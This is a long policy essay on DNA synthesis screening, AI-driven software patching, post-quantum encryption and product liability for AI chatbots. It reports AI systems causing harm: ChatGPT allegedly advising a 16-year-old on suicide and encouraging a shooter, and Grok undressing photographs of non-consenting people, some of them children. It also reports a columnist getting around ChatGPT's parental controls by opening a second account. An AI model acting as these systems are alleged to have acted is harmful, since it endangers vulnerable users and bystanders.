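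The law's text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), makes the 2024 framework the "sole operative version" unless the legislature amends it, but the White House replaced that framework within weeks, on 5 November. The old framework let suppliers vouch for themselves, and some that did so screened poorly in later tests. California has therefore made a voluntary standard mandatory, but that standard is weaker than its replacement.

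The new federal policy has better checks. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and benchtop machines must refuse jobs that approved software has not cleared. Researchers who buy from suppliers that don't follow these rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. But the policy binds only people who receive federal money for life sciences. A private laboratory in Texas may still buy from a supplier that checks nothing, though California forbids this. A future president could also change the policy without Congress. Bills in Congress to cover the whole market were still pending in mid-November.

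These measures have taken a long time. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, but the federal government did not issue voluntary guidance until 2010. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe American practice as a series of "reactive steps". The November policy arrived 15 months after its deadline and takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

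Rules in rich countries also don't cover a large part of the market. Of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, 25 per cent are in the United States, 11 per cent in the European Union and 33 per cent in China. If every American and European supplier screened and nobody else did, coverage would be 36 per cent, well short of the level at which the Sentinel Bio model shows much benefit. Including China's suppliers would raise it to 69 per cent. Voluntary screening elsewhere adds to coverage, as do rules that apply to foreign companies when they sell to American customers.

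Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, use a wider count of more than 700 suppliers and report that only a small fraction have screening that an outsider can identify. Many of the rest are in poorer countries whose governments have never considered screening. An unscreened order from one of these suppliers could start a pandemic that would spread to other countries. The researchers suggest letting suppliers there adopt screening in stages, since an all-or-nothing standard may keep them out.

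Once screening is in place, it does not depend on AI developers restricting their models, because the supplier checks the order. Until then, safeguards on the models have to provide part of the protection. It is hard to say how urgent this is. In an eight-week trial partly funded by Sentinel Bio, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus. However, novices with AI did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks, and the models have improved a good deal since.

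### Finding flaws faster than repairing them

AI has already sped up the work of defending software. Bengio and colleagues mention Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that reportedly stopped an attempt in 2025 to exploit a software flaw, and the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition to build systems that secure critical software. Mozilla used the same kind of tool to make a record number of repairs to Firefox in April 2026.

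But after a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it, often after testing that it won't break anything. Suppose a hospital's suppliers send it 200 fixes a month, which is as many as its staff can install. If AI triples the number of flaws that suppliers find and fix, the hospital falls behind by 400 fixes a month and has 2,400 waiting after half a year. It may then be less safe than before, because a published fix shows attackers where the weakness was. The staff can install the most urgent fixes first if they know which those are.

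Organisations were slow to repair software flaws even before AI increased the number of repairs needed. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, while mass attacks typically appeared within five days.

Developers' main answer is to let defenders use the strongest models first. The "defenders window", a term Lehane borrowed from Greg Brockman, is another name for the adaptation buffer, so this defence depends heavily on developers staging their releases. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments could also press companies to make early access cheaper.

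A discount on tools that find software flaws would help a small software company more than a hospital. The hospital can't rewrite the program that runs its scanner, so such a tool would only add to the list of flaws it can't fix. It would gain more if the scanner's manufacturer had the tool and sent an engineer to install the corrected program. Users don't have to install fixes for software that updates itself, as most browsers do.

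Another approach is to reduce the number of repairs needed. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is funding a project to translate old programs from C into Rust, which prevents most of the dangerous memory mistakes that programmers can make in C. This would remove a class of flaws, as CISA wants software makers to do, and the public would pay for part of it through taxes.

Hurried repairs can themselves cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a run of failures between 11 and 17 November that hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the aviation regulator also grounded flights across the United States. The government and the companies found no sign that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.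 But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found.

One outage in a bad week is weak evidence that patching has become dangerous. Still, the NSA has more security expertise than almost any other organisation, and a hospital that rushed the same patches would have fewer people to test them and patients who depend on its systems. Telling everyone to patch faster may replace some break-ins with outages.

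### Replacing encryption

Encryption protects bank transfers and medical records without requiring any effort from the people who use them. Much of it relies on mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time but a large enough quantum computer could. NIST therefore published replacements in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

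Organisations have to switch encryption well before a computer can break the old kind, because an eavesdropper can store messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca showed that some secrets will leak if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the switch takes, and z is the number of years until attackers can break the old encryption. A clinic that must protect its records for 20 years and needs five years to switch is safe only if z is at least 25.

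Two separate developments in late November 2026 affected this changeover. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, whose results an internal Claude model had found and a computer had checked. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. For n = 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial formula, n^(log₂ n), gives about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰⁸ for 2ⁿ.

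In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the attack a large theoretical advance that does not break either NIST standard. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to carry on switching. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

US officials also called that week for organisations to switch from today's encryption faster, after unpublished discoveries about it. Britain's cybersecurity agency says these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders cannot judge how serious the discoveries are while they remain secret.

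Someone who mistakenly believed that Anthropic's attack on lattices prompted the officials' warning might delay moving to lattice encryption, even though the panel and the officials both want the move to continue. Running an old encryption method and a new one together is a sensible precaution, because an attacker then has to break both.

Keeping a weakness secret gives defenders some time, as staged release does for software, but it may not give them enough. Open-weight models have been matching leading ones within months on other tasks, so another model could rediscover an unpublished weakness. NIST's 2024 draft timetable, by contrast, allowed until 2035 to retire the old methods. Whoever finds such a weakness can help by warning defenders first, but can't keep it secret for the nine years until 2035.

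Whoever runs the equipment has to do the work and pay for it. Phone makers, browser makers and large cloud companies can switch billions of people over in an ordinary update. Small firms mostly have to wait for their suppliers, and poorer countries will probably keep older equipment running for longer. A hospital scanner bought this year may still be in use in 2035, and if its manufacturer has stopped issuing updates by then, the hospital can only disconnect it or buy another.

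## Users, parents and developers before the law

Product liability law determines when companies must compensate people hurt by their products. A hospital has to pay to replace an outdated scanner, but if the old one injures a patient first, a court may make the manufacturer pay for the injury. By assigning the loss and the legal responsibility, the law gives whoever has to pay a reason to prevent injuries.

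### Warnings and safer designs

Each American state has its own product liability law, but courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of legal principles by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Under the third edition, quoted in a course outline from NYU School of Law (2014), a product can be defective in three ways. It may depart from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. It may come with inadequate instructions or warnings. Or its design may be at fault, because a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.

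A clear warning doesn't always excuse a maker for keeping a dangerous design. Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement, quoted in *Remove Child Before Washing*, a company must adopt a safer design if it can reasonably do so and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. The comment states that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If no safer design is reasonably possible, an adequate warning is normally enough. A print worker whose health suffered from solvent-based ink would therefore have a good case if a plant-based ink worked just as well, and a poor one if it did not.

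The previous edition was more favourable to manufacturers. Under its comment j, a seller could assume that people would read and obey a warning, and a product that was safe when used as instructed was not defective. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case that shows the difference. A man saw a prominent warning against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, with a picture of someone being thrown through the air, and mounted it anyway. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company.

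Restatements bind a court only as far as its state adopts them. California, where most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are, has its own test but treats warnings similarly. In *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), which the legal research company Alexi quotes, a state appeal court held that an adequate warning defeats a failure-to-warn claim but is only "one factor to be weighed in the balance" in a design claim.

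One argument for letting warnings do more is that personal autonomy and consumer choice can sometimes outweigh safety, as Ausness (2014) discusses in *Danger Is My Business*. People may want a cheaper, less safe product or a dangerous activity, and a rule that always required the safest design would take these away. This argument is strongest when the buyer is the only person at risk.

Software companies have also argued that a chatbot is a service or speech, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts increasingly ask whether a particular feature works like an ordinary product component or safety mechanism, which lets them examine defaults and safeguards without deciding whether all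 software is a product. Even a company that wins may first have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments.

### Misuse and terms of use

A company can also defend itself by blaming the customer's use of the product. In 1963 the California Supreme Court held manufacturers strictly liable, but only when a product was "unsafe for its intended use", as In Compliance Magazine recounts. Later courts extended this liability to misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, so if a blade shatters when someone does this, the maker can't blame the customer alone. A customer's failure to follow the instructions can also be foreseeable.

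Foreseeable misuse may still reduce what the company pays. If a California jury puts the damage at $10 million and the user's share of the fault at 30 per cent, the company owes $7 million. Even a user who was 80 per cent at fault would recover $2 million. New Jersey, however, bars victims who are more than half to blame from recovering anything. Rose Cipollone was found 80 per cent at fault there, so her estate received nothing for the tobacco company's failure to warn her.

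A user's breach of the terms of use is usually a weaker defence than it sounds. Under section 18 of the same Restatement, a seller's disclaimers and a buyer's waivers do not block an otherwise valid claim for physical injury from a new product. In California, children can also cancel most contracts they have made. The terms don't bind people who never accepted them, such as a stranger harmed by a user. A company can still use the terms as evidence that it told people what not to do, but they then serve as a kind of warning, subject to the limits that comment l puts on warnings.

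### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on how to end his life, and their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the product to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

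The complaint relies heavily on what OpenAI could see. It alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that none of these flags ended the conversation or brought in a person. It also points to an alternative design that OpenAI already had. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI uses its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. An amended complaint filed that October added that OpenAI had loosened its rules on such conversations in the year before Adam died.

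In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, and users agreed not to rely on the output as their only source of facts.

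"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in that list, because a company that builds a system to detect messages about self-harm has foreseen that people will send them. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

The argument about causation is harder to answer. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the family must still show that the design helped to cause the death, and OpenAI could use Adam's earlier history to dispute that. The 100 referrals could help OpenAI because they show it did something, but they could also help the family, because telling a user to call a helpline and then continuing the conversation leaves the user to act on the advice. Under comment l, the court would ask whether OpenAI could reasonably have done more, such as refusing to discuss methods or alerting someone.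 OpenAI could reply that abruptly cutting off a desperate person could also be dangerous, and a jury might need expert evidence to decide.

No ruling has yet settled these questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until they had a trial judge. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the court found the cases raise common questions of law and fact. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations beyond suicide, such as reinforcing users' delusions.

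The litigation has grown since. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen new complaints over two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, including to parents. This allegation doesn't depend on whether any user broke the rules, because it concerns what the company told the public. Four of the private suits will probably join the coordinated cases.

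In two other cases, the people harmed were not using ChatGPT. One concerns a killing, and federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to make the family wait for the California proceedings, the Daily Journal reports. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. In the other, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Lack of knowledge is a better defence there than in the Raines' case if the gunman's messages were vaguer than Adam's, but OpenAI can't argue that the victims misused ChatGPT.

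### Grok's images

The same contrast between users and bystanders explains why a dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, moved much faster. Grok answers posts publicly on Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users discovered that it would edit photographs on request to undress people or put them in bikinis. Many of those people were strangers to the user, and some were children.

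Musk first placed responsibility on users, writing on 3 January 2026 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. His statement is correct about criminal responsibility, but it did not change what Grok would do. On 9 January X limited public image requests to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

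The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The period includes days before and after Musk's warning, so the total can't be used to tell whether the threat deterred anyone. But at that scale, enforcement alone could have achieved little. At one hour per image, 3 million images would occupy about 1,700 investigators for a year. The images of children would occupy 13, which is feasible, but they would be acting only after the images had been made.

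Later in January, nine Reuters reporters tested the restrictions by submitting photographs of themselves and one another. Reuters reported that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images as before, but that the separate Grok chatbot made them in response to 45 of 55 requests, and to 29 of 43 in a second round. The reporters had often told the chatbot that the person in the picture did not consent. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kind of request.

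Publicity and the threat of prosecution could also have reduced the public images, so this is far from a controlled experiment. The chatbot is a useful comparison, though, because it kept making the pictures even though its users faced the same warning and publicity. The rivals' refusals also show that a safer design was available. In the terms used for voice cloning, Musk's first response shifted the burden from the developer to users, and the later blocks shifted some of it back.

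People who appeared in the images were not bound by X's terms unless they used X. One woman who used X sued xAI in New York over altered pictures of herself, and xAI countersued, alleging that X's terms required her to sue in Texas. Authorities elsewhere targeted the tool itself. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making non-consensual nude images of people in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. In May negotiators agreed to add a ban on "nudifier" applications to the EU's AI Act.

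Holding users responsible is compatible with controlling the tool. In its June 2026 agenda, OpenAI asks legislators to clarify liability for people who deliberately produce or solicit abuse images of children. It also says companies should build their systems to detect and refuse such attempts before harm occurs.

### What parental controls ask of parents

Parental controls give families some of a developer's power over its product, along with the job of using it. A parent has to know that the controls exist, open an account, persuade the child to link to it and choose the settings. In the hierarchy used by workplace safety specialists, parental controls are closer to protective equipment, which workers have to put on, than to a guard built into a saw.

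O'Leary (2026) explains in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that ChatGPT's controls let parents manage key settings and receive notifications in high-risk situations. Lehane also mentions quiet hours, study hours and reminders to take a break. Google lets parents turn off its Gemini chatbot through Family Link, its service for supervising children's accounts. Two other companies have relied less on parents. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it prepared a new version with parental controls.

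The clearest figures on how many families use such tools come from social media, and they are low. In January 2024 the head of Snapchat told the US Senate that about 400,000 of its 20 million American teenage users, or 2 per cent, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The *Washington Post* reported the same month that fewer than 10 per cent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022, and that few of their parents had changed any settings. Parents may be more likely to use these tools for chatbots after the publicity about Adam Raine, so these rates are only a rough guide.

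There is also little sign that the controls work well when parents do use them. An internal Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which emerged during a trial in 2026, found almost no link between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their own social media use. Parents may supervise more closely when a child is already struggling, which could hide a benefit of supervision. In October 2025, a *Washington Post* columnist got around ChatGPT's new controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening another account.

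OpenAI has since closed part of that gap itself. According to O'Leary, ChatGPT now estimates users' ages and automatically places those estimated to be under 18 in a version for teenagers, whose protections are "part of the baseline experience". A teenager with a second account may therefore still get these protections if the estimate is right.

The default setting matters because most parents never change it. Suppose 5 in 100 teenagers have a linked parent. A time limit that parents must turn on protects at most those 5. If the limit is on by default, it covers the 95 without a linked parent and any of the other 5 whose parents leave it on.

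### Adam's Law in California

California has now written this principle into law. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, along with twelve other bills to protect children online. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom said at the press conference that parents "can't compete" with the engineering and the algorithms.

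An earlier law had relied more on telling people about the danger. SB 243, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, made companies disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, though it also required a protocol for conversations about suicide and let injured people sue. SB 1119 mostly regulates the product. Its main requirements, in the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes, apply from July 2027:

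- A company must determine which users are children, or else give everyone the children's protections.
- Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and reduce them.
- Unless a parent changes the settings, a child gets no push notifications, at most an hour in one session and two hours a day, and tight limits on the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.
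- The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be human or discouraging a child from confiding in an adult.
- If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

If no parent has linked an account, nobody can switch the default settings off. Parents can still relax them, and companies must actively tell parents how. From 2028 companies must also test with real families whether people can find and use the controls. Some of the work still falls to parents, because the two-hour limit covers only one company's chatbots, and a child who reaches it can open a rival's.

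Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages when a breach of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, defaults or harmful outputs injures a child, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. The first audits are due by 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

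Earlier, tougher drafts of SB 1119 included punitive damages for families and a general duty not to expose children to unreasonable risk, but the final version dropped both. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that amendments a few days before the vote narrowed the situations in which families could sue, and that it was unclear whether Sam Altman had any part in this. However, the law expressly leaves companies' other legal duties in place, so a family like the Raines could still bring ordinary product liability claims, and complying with SB 1119 would not be a complete defense.

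The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 1119*, records that trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill as too prescriptive, and that the American Innovators Network had opposed it because it thought the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. The exemption from audits partly addresses the concern about start-ups.

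OpenAI came to support this kind of legislation in stages. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in the previous session. In January 2026 the company joined the advocacy group Common Sense Media in backing a ballot measure that, according to Common Sense Media (2026), combined age checks and parental controls with rules against emotional manipulation. It endorsed SB 1119 on 31 August. OpenAI now backs a law, named after Adam Raine, that includes a duty to design against the kind of use its court filing called misuse, although a company can consistently support a new duty while denying that it broke an old one.

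### Disclosure as a shield

Other proposals would let developers reduce their liability by publishing information. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors when a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other professional used their product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the model's specification and a description of its testing, and explain its known limits to the professionals. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

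Lummis's reasoning resembles an old rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer generally warns the doctor instead of the patient. A doctor knows the patient, has training and is already liable for bad treatment, so the doctor may well be the person who can prevent an error at the lowest cost, if a competent check would catch it. The argument is weaker for errors that nobody could spot from the published documents. The patient also loses a possible source of compensation without having agreed to this.

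Illinois's SB 3444 would apply the same bargain to catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A developer of a leading model would not be liable for such a catastrophe if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* quotes OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a single federal framework. Supporters of such limits also fear that open-ended liability would slow useful development. By June, OpenAI's agenda instead praised a different Illinois bill, SB 315, for its "enforceable accountability" when developers fail in their safety duties.

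Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. It would prevent $10 million of harm on average, so leaving it out is negligent under Learned Hand's test, because the safeguard costs less than the harm it would prevent. But negligence falls short of recklessness, so under SB 3444 a developer that had published its reports could leave the safeguard out without owing the victims anything. The reports might embarrass the company into adding it, but only if they showed that the safeguard was missing and somebody with influence over the company read them.

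| Law | What it asks of the developer | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal bill, 2025) | Publish specifications and known limits | Shields against suits over professionals' use |
| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | Publish safety and transparency reports | Shields against suits over catastrophes |
| California SB 1119 (signed 2026) | Build in protections for children | Adds a right to sue |
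| California AB 316 (in force 2026) | Nothing new | Bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | Supply a product as safe as the public may expect | Makes the company pay without proof of fault |

The EU's directive goes furthest in holding companies responsible. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must show that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Companies may have to disclose evidence, and a court can presume a defect if they refuse, or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. EU lawmakers gave this difficulty of proof as a main reason for the change. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a contract can't exclude the company's liability, though the victim's own carelessness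 can reduce the award.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, so Deborah Del Mastro could not have used it to recover her money from the maker of the cloning tool. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which protects volunteers. A company that builds such software into a product it sells remains liable for the product.

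### AI literacy as an employer's duty

The law can also decide who has to provide education. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The measures must take account of what the staff already know and whom the system will affect. Employees still receive training, but the business that chose the system has to organise it, rather than the employees themselves.

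In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage companies to do the same. It argued that a single obligation for every kind of business burdened smaller firms in particular, and that companies were unsure how to comply. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026. They accepted that governments should promote AI literacy but wanted this to supplement the companies' duty, not replace it.

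The authorities have the better argument about who can do the job, because an employer knows which AI tools its staff use and for what, while a ministry can offer only general advice. The Commission's doubts about the duty's value are also reasonable, because "sufficient" has no fixed meaning. A firm could comply with slides that its staff skip, as many hospital employees did with their phishing lessons. The question matters less for high-risk systems, because a separate rule requires the organisations using them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.
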